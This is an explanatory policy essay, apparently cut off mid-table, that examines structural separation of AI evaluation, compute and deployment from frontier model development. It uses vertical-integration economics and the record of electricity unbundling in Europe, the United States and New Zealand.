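# Should AI evaluators and compute providers be structurally separated from frontier developers?

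## What would it mean to separate evaluation, compute or deployment from model development?

Structural separation is a rule that keeps two linked activities in different organisations. Governments have used it to keep railways out of coal mining and banks out of commerce, and to take electricity grids away from the companies that generate power. In AI, it would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It could stop them from sharing an owner with the bodies that test those models, the suppliers of computing power, or the businesses that sell products built on them. A legislature could adopt any one of these bans without the others.

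Frontier developers already have ties to evaluation, compute and deployment businesses. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for security faults. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and its primary cloud supplier, under terms that Microsoft (2026) published in April. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models to firms that make coding assistants, and also sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) recounts how Anthropic cut off one such customer, Windsurf, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes business users leaving Cursor, another of these customers, for Claude Code.

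In 2026, proposals to cut or police such ties arose from two concerns, competition and dangerous models. On competition, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, published a white paper in March whose reform options include a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking in the United States. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that Congress make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. Concern about dangerous models had, by September, led to many proposals to bring outside assessors to AI developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys these state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Both groups of proposals refer to independence and conflicts of interest,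 but they respond to different complaints.

### The four activities

Ramzanali and Rajan describe the industry as a stack of chips, cloud computing, foundation models and applications, in which each layer generally depends on those beneath it. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that users can adapt to many tasks. Some companies operate in every layer. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and uses them in its search engine.

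*Development* is training a model, including the later rounds that shape how it behaves. *Compute* is the supply of chips or cloud data centres, the two lowest layers of the stack, that developers use to train and run models.

*Deployment* means making a model available to users or building products on it. A developer can sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model for a fee. It can also sell a finished product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. A ban on finished products would still let the developer sell API access, making it something like a wholesaler. The developer's own staff also use the model, for instance to write the company's code. Neither a ban on finished products nor a ban on selling access would affect this internal deployment, because it isn't a separate business that could be sold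 off.

*Evaluation* is testing a model or reviewing a developer's claims about its safety. An evaluator that checks compliance with a stated standard can be called an auditor. Evaluation is not part of the stack, because no application runs on an evaluation and a developer can train and sell a model without one. An evaluator produces a judgement, which is valuable because other people rely on it, such as a hospital choosing a system or a regulator deciding whether to allow a release.

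### Degrees of separation

Separation can take several forms, which the table lists from weakest to strictest. Most of the terms come from electricity and other network industries, where regulators call separation "unbundling".

| Degree | Who owns | Who manages | Who sees the information | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | One company | One management | Anyone inside the company; the regulator also sees each activity's costs and internal prices | The company, from both activities |
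| Functional separation | One company | Separate managers and staff | Each unit sees its own customers' data, behind internal barriers | The company still gains from both; managers' bonuses can follow their own unit |
| Legal separation | One parent, two companies | A board for each company | Each company keeps its own records; the parent sees what an owner may see | The parent, from both companies |
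| Independent system operator | The integrated firm keeps the assets | A separate body runs them | The separate body holds the operating data | The firm earns a return on assets that it no longer directs |
| Ownership separation | No common controlling owner | Unconnected managements | Information crosses only by contract or legal duty | Each owner, from its own activity |

Separate accounts let a regulator see whether a cloud business charges its sister company less than it charges outside customers, but they don't directly change anyone's behaviour. Functional separation goes further, because the people who set terms for outside customers no longer work for the people who compete with those customers. Under legal separation, the two sides need contracts with each other, which leaves a paper trail, and the directors of each company owe duties to that company. But everyone involved knows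 that the same shareholders still collect both companies' profits.

European energy law has a reinforced version of legal separation, the independent transmission operator. Elektor's *Charming unbundling* describes it as a network company that remains a subsidiary of the energy group. To protect their independence, its managers face cooling-off periods when they move between the two companies, and their pay cannot depend on the parent. Under a stronger measure, the independent system operator, the energy group keeps its share of the grid's assets but loses control over them. The operator makes the investment decisions, and the group must finance those the national regulator approves.

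The nearest equivalent in AI would let Microsoft or Amazon keep ownership of its data centres while an outside body decided which developers got capacity, when, and on what terms. No such body exists for the commercial cloud. In a loose counterpart for evaluation, a developer would keep its model on its own servers while an outside body chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish.

How strict ownership separation is depends largely on what counts as an owner. The European Union's *Directive 2009/72/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) bars the same persons from controlling both a transmission system and a business that generates or supplies power. Because the test is control, minority shareholdings can be allowed. The directive also lets member states choose an independent system operator or the reinforced subsidiary instead, if an integrated company already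 owned the grid in September 2009.

A control test could miss financial stakes in AI companies. In 2025 Google owned 14% of Anthropic with no voting rights or board seats, according to Data Center Dynamics, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon holds its stake in Anthropic as convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock. A rule copied from the electricity directive might allow both holdings. But a shareholder without a vote still profits when the company does well, so it has some reason to favour that company over its rivals. To remove that incentive, a law would have to cover financial interests as well as control.

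Contracts also limit what separating ownership would achieve. If Microsoft sold all its OpenAI shares, it would still have a very large customer to keep happy. Its April terms with OpenAI give it a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

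Separation can mean many different rules. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists options that include keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, making the big technology firms divest their clouds, keeping model companies out of other AI markets, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. These would produce quite different industries. For example, the first would let Google keep its cloud but require it to give up Gemini, while the second would do the reverse. None of the four covers evaluators.

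### The non-structural alternative

A legislature can also regulate companies' conduct without changing their ownership. A non-discrimination rule requires a company to serve its rivals on the same terms as its own business. Ramzanali and Rajan propose one for models, under which a developer could not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality of service among similarly situated users, including its own products. If Claude Code got faster responses from a Claude model than a competing assistant did, Anthropic would need a justification. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes neutrality rules for the cloud that would require providers to serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally. These rules would target practices such as charging customers to move their data out or copying the tools that customers have built.

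Much depends on the meaning of "unreasonably". Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a developer may refuse to serve a criminal group or slow down a spammer. Someone then has to decide case by case which refusals are legitimate, while the supplier holds most of the evidence and still has an incentive to discriminate. The recitals of the European Union's electricity directive take the stricter position that separation is effective only if it removes that incentive. But a conduct rule leaves the company intact, so it keeps whatever it saves by doing both activities together. A regulator can also tighten or drop the rule later, which is much harder with a divestiture.

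### Harm to rivals and false assurance

When a developer launches a product that competes with one built on its model, it can cut off the other company's access to the model, raise the price, slow the service or withhold the newest version. Economists call this foreclosure. The developer loses the company's fees but may gain its customers. A cloud provider that owns part of a developer could treat other developers the same way. The affected business has its own records of the service it received, and because it has money at stake, it has good reason to check them and complain, though it may not be able to prove slight throttling.

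False assurance occurs when an evaluator reports that a model is safer than the evidence supports and other people act on the report. It could happen even if there were only one developer and no competition to harm. An evaluator might soften its findings because the developer owns it, or equally because the developer pays its fee, decides whether to hire it again, or controls how much of the model it can see. The people who bear the risk did not commission the report and usually cannot check it, so there may be no complaint until something has gone wrong.

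A remedy for one problem can therefore leave the other unchanged. Separating every cloud from every developer may give rival developers fairer access to chips, but each could still publish flattering tests of its own model. Placing an independent evaluator in every developer would not have kept Windsurf from losing its access to Claude. A single tie only occasionally raises both worries. For example, a developer that owns a widely used testing tool could let it work badly with competitors' models and test the developer's own models too leniently.

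Degrees of separation also have different effects on cloud businesses and evaluators. Separating ownership removes most of a cloud business's motive to favour one developer, except for any motive its contracts still create. An evaluator can share no shareholders with any developer and still get all its income from developers' fees, so for evaluators the last column of the table matters at least as much as the first. Information barriers protect a cloud's customers, because a developer does not want a competitor to learn how much capacity it is renting or when its next training run begins. But an evaluator needs more information than an ordinary outsider gets, so barriers between it and the developer can make its work worse.

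The two aims sometimes conflict. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing developer, and OpenAI sells its own coding agent, so the decision looks like a textbook refusal to supply a rival. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, which mattered more as OpenAI's models grew more capable. Both descriptions could be true. A strict duty to supply would protect Cursor, but it would also prevent developers from withholding a dangerous model from a customer they distrust.

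### Outside evaluation and a developer's own tests

Separating evaluation from development could mean requiring developers to submit to outside evaluation, barring them from owning or controlling the outside evaluator, or barring them from testing their own models. The last is close to unworkable, because developers test throughout training to learn whether a change has improved the model or made it misbehave. Without those tests, a company would build worse models and find their faults later.

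In financial reporting, a company employs its own bookkeepers, but an outside auditor signs the accounts. Independence rules apply to the auditor's opinion, which investors rely on. A similar arrangement for AI would let a developer test its own models as much as it liked, but whoever issues the verdict that a regulator, buyer or insurer uses would have to be separate from the developer.

The Center for Democracy and Technology says in an explainer that outside evaluation could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than a purely internal review. It also warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. This limits what any form of separation can do, because even a fully independent evaluator can still give false assurance if its tests are poor.

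A mandate for outside evaluation also leaves open how much of the testing the evaluator does. It might run its own tests on the model, or only read the developer's results and comment on them. In the second case, the developer chooses which questions to put to the model, whoever owns the evaluator.

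## When does an integrated owner have reason to discriminate, and what does separation cost?

A company that owns a supplier and also one of the supplier's customers doesn't automatically gain by treating the other customers badly. A rival that loses sales buys less from the supplier, so the owner loses supply revenue before it gains anything from discriminating. Whether discrimination is profitable depends on a few quantities, and a government that understands them can judge how much separation a market needs before imposing the costs.

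### The discrimination test

Suppose a cloud company owns an AI developer and also rents computing power to a rival developer. For simplicity, assume each subscription a developer sells needs one unit of computing. The cloud business earns a margin *m* on each unit it rents to the rival. If it worsens the rival's service, for instance by delivering new chips late, the rival loses subscriptions. A share *s* of them moves to the company's own developer, which earns a margin *d* on each. The rest go to other developers or disappear.

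The managers who decide how to treat the rival may care less about the downstream business (the developer, which uses the input) than about the upstream one (the cloud, which supplies it). Let *w* be the weight they give to a dollar of downstream profit, when a dollar of the cloud's own profit counts as 1. They gain by discriminating when

*w · s · d > m*

With the invented figures *m* = 10, *d* = 30 and *s* = 0.5, each subscription the rival loses costs the cloud 10 and brings the company's developer 15 on average. A fully integrated company (*w* = 1) therefore discriminates. Managers who valued a downstream dollar at less than two-thirds of their own would not, because 15*w* would be less than 10.

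If *d* rises to 100 and *s* to 0.9, values that are also invented, the downstream gain is 90, and any weight above 0.11 is enough to give the owner reason to discriminate. A cloud company with a 14% stake in a developer, as Google had in Anthropic in 2025, would pass that threshold through its share of the profits alone. If a developer instead owned part of the cloud company, the stake would matter only if the developer could influence the cloud company's managers.

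Competition agencies use a version of this test, which *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis* (Pittman, 2021) calls the "vertical arithmetic". In that version, a sale that moves to the company's own business still uses the input, so the group keeps the upstream margin on it. The simple test works only if *d* is the whole margin on a downstream sale, with the input counted at cost. If the company's developer instead pays the cloud the same price as everyone else, the cloud recovers *m* on each subscription that moves, and the condition becomes *s·m + w·s·(d − m) > m*. This changes nothing for a fully integrated company, but the threshold for *w* falls from 2/3 to 1/2 in the first invented market and from 0.11 to just over 0.01 in the second. Charging everyone the same price can therefore make partly independent managers more willing to discriminate in other ways.

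The hardest number to estimate is usually *s*. Pittman suggests starting from market shares. If the company's own business has 50% of the market and the rival has 20%, the company might expect to gain 50/80, or 62.5%, of the rival's lost customers. Officials had better evidence when the cable company Comcast sought control of NBC Universal's television channels in 2010. A recent dispute had taken programmes off a distributor, so they could estimate where viewers went. They concluded that withholding channels from Comcast's rivals could be profitable, and allowed the deal subject to a non-discrimination rule and compulsory arbitration. A similar analysis did not persuade the judge when AT&T bought Time Warner.

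The test leaves out any rise in the final price, and such a rise makes discrimination more attractive. Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, modelled a monopoly supplier whose subsidiary competes with other firms by choosing how much to produce. Degrading the rivals' supply raised both the subsidiary's price and its share of sales, and the supplier gained from degrading it further until the rivals left the market. That result depends on how the firms compete. Mandy and Sappington (2007), in *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries*, found that raising rivals' costs is typically profitable whether firms compete on quantity or on price, but that making rivals' products less attractive is often unprofitable under price competition.

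Kadner-Graziano (2024) points out in *Vertical mergers without foreclosure* that an incentive to discriminate is also harmless if the owner can't act on it. A rival that can easily move to another cloud loses few sales. If it can't move, the owner may not need to withhold anything. Rogerson (2020) argues that an integrated supplier can charge rivals more simply because integration makes a breakdown in negotiations less costly for it.

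### How separation lowers the weight

Separation can lower *w* but leaves *m*, *d* and *s* roughly unchanged. Separate accounts alone keep *w* at 1. Stricter degrees of separation lower it by changing managers' bonuses, then also their legal duties, and the strictest removes the downstream stake altogether. An independent system operator comes close to this, but its managers still need the owner's cooperation. The table applies invented weights to the two invented markets above, where managers discriminate if the gain exceeds 10.

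| Degree | *w* | Gain, first market | Gain, second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full integration | 1 | 15 | 90 |
| Separate accounts | 1 | 15 | 90 |
| Functional separation | 0.6 | 9 | 54 |
| Legal separation | 0.2 | 3 | 18 |
| Independent system operator | 0.05 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Ownership separation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Functional separation is enough to deter discrimination in the first market, but even legal separation fails to do so in the second. A non-discrimination rule instead leaves *w* at 1 and adds an expected penalty to the cost of discriminating. To deter an integrated company, that penalty, discounted for the chance that nobody notices, would have to be at least 5 per lost sale in the first market and 80 in the second.

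*Imperfect Legal Unbundling of Monopolistic Bottlenecks* (Höffler and Kranz, 2007) derives this weight for a customer that owns a share σ of its supplier. In the model, the customer can manipulate the supplier's managers, at a cost of *c* for every dollar of profit they sacrifice on its behalf. As a shareholder it also loses σ of that dollar, so it manipulates them only when its downstream gain is more than σ + *c* times the supplier's loss. The managers then behave as if they put a weight of *w* = 1/(σ + *c*) on the customer's downstream profit. With an invented *c* of 0.5, the weight is 0.67 for a sole owner and 1.33 for the owner of a quarter, who does more harm because other shareholders bear three-quarters of the supplier's loss.

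This assumes both find the managers equally easy to influence, which they probably wouldn't. Outside shareholders want the supplier itself to make money, so they have reason to watch its managers and raise *c*. Höffler and Kranz think a substantial minority holding, perhaps 20%, might give outsiders enough at stake to do this.

A stake in a supplier can change prices even if it carries no influence over the supplier. Hunold and Stahl (2016), in *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation*, imagine a retailer that receives 25% of its supplier's profit. The supplier has no production costs and charges 100 a unit. The retailer collects 25 whenever a competitor buys a unit from the supplier, so it has less reason to win customers from that competitor and more reason to raise its price. But it also gets back a quarter of what it pays for its own supplies, which pushes its price down.

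### Two mark-ups instead of one

The best-known cost of separation is double marginalisation, which arises even if nobody discriminates. Two firms with market power each add a mark-up, and the second ignores how its mark-up affects the first.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, the input costs 20 a unit to make, and turning it into the final product costs nothing. A single firm's profit is (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*), which is greatest at a price of 60, halfway between 20 and 100. At that price it sells 40 units and makes 1,600.

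If the firm is split in two, the downstream firm pays an input price *t* and, by the same reasoning, charges halfway between *t* and 100, so it sells (100 − *t*)/2 units. The supplier foresees this and chooses *t* to maximise (*t* − 20)(100 − *t*)/2, which gives *t* = 60. The final price rises by a third, from 60 to 80, and sales halve from 40 to 20. The supplier makes 800 and the downstream firm 400, for a total of 1,200, which is less than the integrated firm made.

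Because both firms lose, they have a reason to write a better contract. The supplier could charge its actual cost of 20 a unit, plus a fixed fee of 1,000. The downstream firm would then set a price of 60 and make 1,600, or 600 after the fee, and both firms would do better than under two mark-ups. *The arguments for and against ownership unbundling of energy transmission networks* (Pollitt, 2007) dismisses double marginalisation in energy because networks already use multi-part tariffs like this and often charge close to cost for an extra unit.

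Such contracts can become a way to discriminate. *Legal Unbundling can be a Golden Mean between Vertical Integration and Ownership Separation* (Höffler and Kranz, 2008) describes a wholesale discount for large volumes that Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, once offered. Only its own subsidiary was big enough to qualify, and the regulator ruled against the discount.

A regulated input price also reduces the loss. At a price of 30 in the same invented market, the downstream firm charges 65 and sells 35 units, and the two firms together make 1,575. At 20 the loss disappears, but the supplier earns nothing towards fixed costs, such as building the network.

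### When foreclosure gains a monopolist nothing

The same market illustrates an old argument that a monopolist seldom gains from foreclosure. If many identical firms compete downstream and add no mark-up, the supplier charges them 60, they charge customers 60, and the supplier makes the full 1,600. Buying one of them and cutting off the rest would add nothing, because the supplier already collects all the profit the market can yield. In the test, *d* equals *m*, so *s·d* can't exceed *m*.

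Robert Bork and other Chicago School scholars used this "single monopoly profit" argument to oppose most enforcement against vertical mergers. Salop (2018), in *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement*, replies that the argument holds only when three conditions are all met. The supplier must be an unregulated monopolist safe from new entrants, its customers must use the input in fixed proportion to their other inputs, and competition among those customers must be perfect.

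Price regulation is the exception that matters most for electricity grids. If a regulator caps the input price at 30, the competing firms sell 70 units at 30 and the supplier makes only 700. If the supplier shuts them out and sells everything itself at 60, it makes 1,600 again. Potential entry is another exception. Salop imagines an upstream and a downstream monopolist, each the only firm likely to enter the other's market. If they merge, neither market faces a threat of entry.

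He also argues that when there are only a few suppliers and one stops serving rivals, the others may be able to charge those rivals more. A market with a few large cloud providers and a few frontier developers is closer to this case than to Bork's. That makes foreclosure possible, though it doesn't show that any company has gained by it.

### Lost savings, smaller networks and the bill for reorganising

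Two activities can cost less to run in one firm, for example because they share staff and information. Economists have measured these savings, called economies of scope, in electricity, where separation put some of them at risk. Whether customers are worse off without the savings depends on who sets the final price. In *On the Merits of Vertical Divestiture*, Sappington (2006) analysed a market in which the firm with the lowest cost wins every customer by charging just under the second-lowest firm's cost.

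Suppose, with invented numbers, that every firm pays 50 for an input. Two rivals have further costs of 10 and 11, while the integrated firm's are 20, or 15 with the savings from integration. The integrated firm can also raise each rival's costs by 2 without being detected. Under separation, the lower-cost rival charges 61, which is the other rival's total cost. Under integration it charges 63, because sabotage has raised the other rival's cost and the integrated firm's savings are too small to affect the price. If the lower-cost rival faces only the integrated firm, it charges 70 under separation but 65 under integration, because the savings make the integrated firm a stronger competitor. Separation is thus better for customers where the independent firms already compete closely with each other. Sappington adds that integration can still produce more total value, including profits, and that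 customers may share in the savings if a regulator uses them to lower the input price.

Separation can also leave a supplier with too little reason to invest. In *Network investment under legal and ownership unbundling*, Cremer and De Donder (2011) modelled a network owner that first chooses the network's size and then charges whatever its two customers will pay for the available capacity. Keeping the network small keeps that charge high but reduces the customers' profit. An owner that also owns the customers takes this loss into account, so it builds more than an owner with no stake in them. In a numerical example, the best size for society was 12.2 units. The network owner built 10.5 units if it owned both customers, 7.6 if it owned one and 5.9 if it owned neither.

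Separation also has one-off costs, which Pollitt says include new computer systems and the renegotiation of long-term contracts. Part of the renegotiation cost is a transfer from one party to the other, but the legal fees are a net loss. He expects reorganisation to cost less when a government is already restructuring an industry or still owns the company.

The sale can also have unintended effects. When Britain limited the number of pubs that breweries could own, the firms specialised by selling assets to one another. Brewing and pub ownership both became more concentrated, and prices rose.

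### Legal separation as a middle way

Legal separation might avoid much of this expense. In the 2008 paper, Höffler and Kranz consider a supplier that belongs to one of its customers but has fully independent managers, who maximise only the supplier's profit. A regulator fixes the input price above cost, so the supplier earns more whenever the whole industry sells more, whoever makes the sale. Its managers therefore have no reason to sabotage any customer. The owner receives the supplier's profit, so it also wants the industry to grow.

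In the earlier invented market, with a regulated price of 30, a downstream firm that doesn't own the supplier sells 35 units at 65. A firm that does own it gets the mark-up of 10 back as profit, so it treats the input's real cost as 20 and sells 40 units at 60. If it has competitors, it may also cut its price to make them cut theirs, because they will then buy more input from its supplier. Output under this arrangement is at least as high as under either full integration or ownership separation.

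The result rests on strong assumptions. If the managers give weight to the owner's downstream profit, output falls, and ownership separation can do better when regulation is weak. If the owner receives only a fixed return on its assets, as under an independent system operator, it loses its reason to expand. Höffler and Kranz also warn that without price regulation the outcome can be very bad. The supplier could charge its owner an extremely high price, which the owner would willingly pay because the money comes back as profit, and then sabotage the owner's competitors so that the owner buys more.

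The effect of separation also depends on which business becomes independent. If the downstream business gets independent managers while the supplier's managers still pursue the group's profit, output is no higher than under ownership separation and may be lower. The supplier still has reason to sabotage the downstream business's rivals, and the downstream business no longer has reason to expand for the supplier's benefit. Google would create this arrangement if it moved Gemini into a separate subsidiary and left its cloud managers responsible for the whole group's profit.

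*Legal vs Ownership Unbundling in Network Industries* (Crémer, Cremer and De Donder, 2006) also favours legal over ownership separation, but for a nearly opposite reason. In the model, the supplier owns one or both of its customers, and the supplier's managers build more because they consider the group's profit. The model has no price regulator and assumes that legal separation has already ended discrimination. In the later paper, Cremer and De Donder acknowledge that if the managers also made investment decisions independently, legal and ownership separation would give the same result. To keep the advantage of legal separation, a real law would therefore have to stop managers from favouring their sister company over its rivals while still having them consider its profit when they plan investment.

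Pollitt calls the assumptions of the 2006 model extreme and objects that it ignores the information an integrated group can exploit. He also notes that some integrated electricity companies appear to have built too little transmission, which the model can't explain. He wrote for Ofgem, the British energy regulator, and Cremer and De Donder had financial support from the energy company GDF-Suez, so neither side was wholly detached. In *Unbundling, Regulation and Pricing*, Heim, Krieger and Liebensteiner (2018) found that legal separation lowered local grid charges in Germany by 5% to 9%, which gives it some support. But those grids had regulated revenues. No regulator sets the price of cloud computing or of access to a frontier model, so Höffler and Kranz's case for legal separation doesn't carry over to AI without price regulation.

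## What did unbundling achieve in electricity?

Supplying electricity to a household involves four stages. Power stations generate it, a high-voltage transmission grid carries it across the country, lower-voltage distribution lines carry it around a town or district, and a retailer buys it wholesale and bills the household. Several companies can compete to generate or sell power, but a second set of wires would cost too much to build, so each network remains a regulated monopoly.

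Before governments opened the industry to competition, one company often ran all four stages. New firms that wanted to generate or sell power then had to use a competitor's wires. The owner could delay their connections, or book some of its retail costs to the network so that everyone who used the wires paid them. Massachusetts responded in 1997 by separating generation from the wires. *The value of storage in electricity distribution* (2025) lists 13 American states and the District of Columbia where investor-owned utilities may own power stations or networks but not both.

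Access to the transmission grid determines which large power stations can compete in the wholesale market, but Thomas (2007), in *A critique of the European Commission’s evidence*, put transmission at only perhaps 5% of a small consumer's electricity price, compared with about 30% for distribution. A finding about transmission may therefore not hold for distribution, or the reverse.

### From separate accounts to a choice of models

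The European Union's first electricity directive, in 1996, required network owners to publish separate accounts for their networks. The European Commission later decided that this did not stop owners from favouring their own generation and retail businesses. A second directive in 2003 required legal separation, by July 2004 for transmission and July 2007 for distribution.

In January 2007 the Commission reported that legal separation wasn't working well enough either. Its inquiry had found network companies that discriminated against outsiders and passed information to their sister companies. The Commission also thought common ownership distorted decisions about what to build. It wanted ownership separation, with an independent system operator as the fallback. The final 2009 directive gave member states a third option for transmission, the reinforced form of legal separation.

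Most European transmission grids are now under separate ownership, but distribution has gone no further than legal separation, which applies only to companies with more than 100,000 customers. Heim and colleagues count about 45 such companies in Germany, out of roughly 880.

The Commission had claimed that economic evidence favoured ownership separation, without saying what it was. Senior competition officials then published some, which Thomas rebutted. Their main example was Britain's gas network, where charges had halved and investment had risen. Thomas calculated that 85% of the fall in charges since 1987 came before 2000, when the network became a fully independent company. Much of the fall came from the regulator's decision to allow only a low return on old assets, which investors had bought cheaply at privatisation.

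British Gas had already split off its retail business in 1997. If that counts as the separation, a little under half of the fall came before it. But charges dropped by 21% in 1997 alone, and Thomas attributes that cut to the regulator's new method.

He also found the investment comparison misleading. British network companies agreed their spending with the regulator in five-year cycles and tended to spend most in the final year. The officials' figures for the integrated company covered no final year, while those for the independent company covered two. Public-service unions commission many of the reports from Thomas's research unit, but anyone can check these objections because they concern dates and published price limits.

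### What separation did for transmission

Pollitt, in his 2007 review of transmission, also thought the statistical evidence weak. Governments usually separated the grid while they were privatising companies, opening retail markets and changing price regulation, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one reform. The studies he reviewed disagree:

- Copenhagen Economics compared EU countries from 1990 to 2003 and found lower electricity prices where separation was stricter, but no such effect for gas.
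- Ernst & Young found industrial gas prices about 15% lower in countries with a separate transmission operator. Pollitt warns that countries with cheap gas may simply have been readier to separate.
- Hattori and Tsutsui studied electricity in OECD countries from 1987 to 1999 and found that separation seemed to raise prices. They put legal separation, ownership separation and American system operators in a single category.

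Pollitt gave more weight to case studies of nine places where electricity reform had gone well. In Britain, which had a separately owned grid company, transmission charges fell by 30% in real terms between 1993 and 2005. Chile at first left its transmission business with Endesa, the largest generator, and this delayed new lines that would have helped Endesa's rivals. The problem lasted until Endesa sold the business. By contrast, reform had disappointed in Germany, France and California, none of which had an independently owned grid company that also ran the system.

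Pollitt called this evidence compelling, but had chosen the nine places because they were successful. A government that can force a powerful company to sell its grid may be good at other reforms too. He cited a study by van Koten and Ortmann in which the less corrupt of the EU's 15 older member states had stricter separation laws.

The case studies support independent operation of the grid more strongly than they support forced ownership separation. In all nine places, the grid operator had no power stations to favour. But New York, Texas and PJM, a regional market in the eastern United States, all relied on independent system operators, and in PJM the grid's owners were still part of integrated local utilities.

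Separating transmission from generation also sacrifices economies of scope, such as the savings from planning power stations and lines together. *Vertical disintegration in the European electricity sector* (Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt, 2017) estimated these savings from the accounts of 28 utilities in 16 European countries between 2000 and 2010. Some only generated power, some only ran grids and some did both. The paper fitted an equation that predicts a company's costs from the amount of power it generates and the length of its lines, then compared the predicted cost of one company doing both jobs with the combined cost of two companies doing one each.

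Integration saved the median integrated utility 14%. That utility generated 45.5 terawatt-hours a year and had 5,500 kilometres of lines. A utility of average size, which was more than twice as big, saved 21%. On these figures, competition would have to lower the combined cost of generation and transmission considerably for a full split to pay for itself.

But the estimate is uncertain. Gugler and colleagues cite only one earlier study of generation and transmission, in which Meyer found that integration saved about 4% in the United States between 2001 and 2008. American estimates for generation and distribution range from 4.4% to 42%, depending on the companies, the year and the form of the equation. All these figures come from comparing companies with different structures, so they are predictions of what separation would cost. They also compare a full split with full integration, so they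 can't be used to estimate how much of the saving legal separation would preserve.

### Independent system operators in practice

An independent system operator is meant to give rivals fair access without forcing utilities to sell their grids, and Pollitt's American cases suggest that it can. He cites Tierney and Kahn's estimate that New York's operator brought annual net benefits, compared with the utilities' earlier power pool, worth 5% of the system's production and fixed running costs.

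Building new lines has been harder. When a line is too small to carry all the cheap power available, more expensive stations closer to the customers have to run instead. In PJM, this congestion accounted for 7.7% of all billing in 2006, more than the transmission service did. A utility that owns both the lines and the expensive stations has little reason to propose a new line that would bring in cheaper power, and an operator that owns no assets can't build one. Pollitt also blames American regulators who were unwilling to let companies recover the cost of new lines through their charges.

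Lapuerta (2007), in *The Costs of Moving to a Perfect World*, favours ownership separation in principle but thinks independent operators waste money because they have no financial stake in the results. He points to the National Grid Company, which ran transmission in England and Wales. For its first four years after privatisation, it gained nothing by reducing congestion, and congestion costs more than doubled in real terms. The regulator then introduced rewards and penalties. But National Grid owned its wires, so the example shows that operators need the right incentives whether or not they own the assets.

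Lapuerta would prefer integrated companies to sell at least a minority of the network's shares to outside investors, who would lose money if the network favoured its sister companies. Höffler and Kranz's model of minority shareholders, described above, supports this idea.

Governments still disagree about whether the operator should own the grid. Portugal's energy minister wanted to follow Britain and separate running the system from owning the wires, Roca reported in September 2026 in *Portugal abre las puertas a separar el operador del sistema eléctrico*. South Africa has chosen to keep the two together. Its president confirmed in February that a new transmission operator would own and control the grid's assets, according to *An independent transmission system operator a must, BLSA’s Mavuso argues* (Burger, 2026).

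### New Zealand's forced sale of distribution networks

In 2007 the Commission thought it disproportionate to require ownership separation for distribution. New Zealand had already required it. Its Electricity Industry Reform Act of 1998 barred anyone involved in a local network from owning more than 10% of a business that generated or sold power. Companies had until the end of 2003 to comply, but nearly all had sold their retail businesses by April 1999.

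In *Ownership unbundling in electricity distribution*, Nillesen and Pollitt (2008) studied 28 network companies from 1995 to 2007. Operating costs per unit of electricity fell by about 24% after unbundling. Part of that fall had other causes, such as mergers and better technology, so they used a regression to control for each company's size, its outages and a general trend over time. They attributed a one-off saving of about 17% to unbundling. Customers also spent less time without power.

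In *The Impact of Ownership Unbundling on Cost Efficiency*, Filippini and Wetzel criticised that regression for leaving out the companies' capital and using too rigid an equation. They followed 28 companies from 1996 to 2011, estimated the lowest cost at which each could have done its work, and measured how far its actual cost was above that. Separation improved efficiency by 23% when they counted only operating costs and by 15% when they included the cost of the network.

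Both methods therefore show that costs fell. But almost every company separated within the same year, so neither study could compare them with similar companies that stayed integrated. Nillesen and Pollitt acknowledge that the threat of regulation, or companies tidying up their accounts for the sale, could explain some of the change.

Customers received little of the savings. New Zealand had no specialised electricity regulator in 1998 and relied on companies to publish information about themselves. The network companies kept their charges up and took the savings as profit.

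Retail competition improved only briefly. In areas that once had a single supplier, newcomers' share of customers rose from about 5% to 26%, helped by a new billing method that let households switch without an expensive meter. Meanwhile, power generators were buying the retailers that the networks had sold. The number of retailers fell from 36 in 1998 to 11 in 1999, and the three largest soon had about 70% of the market.

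On Energy, the one large retailer not backed by a generator, had more than 20% of customers but only 5% of generating capacity. In the dry winter of 2001, the country's hydroelectric stations ran short of water, and wholesale prices rose to as much as four times their normal level. On Energy could not cover the gap and left the market. Separation had replaced one kind of integration with another that may have been worse for competition. Thomas made a related criticism of the European Commission, which had identified the integration of generation and retail as a serious problem but proposed no remedy.

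### Why the same authors later judged New Zealand more harshly

In 2008 Nillesen and Pollitt thought New Zealand showed the potential benefits of ownership separation in Europe and the danger of unintended effects. Their later review, *Ownership Unbundling of Electricity Distribution Networks*, is much less favourable. They conclude that the benefits didn't exceed the costs by enough to justify interfering with ownership. They also write in the abstract that separation didn't improve network quality, although their discussion of New Zealand still describes better service and substantially lower costs.

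The table gives averages before and after separation from the two papers. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Measure | New Zealand, 2008 paper | New Zealand, later paper | Netherlands, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
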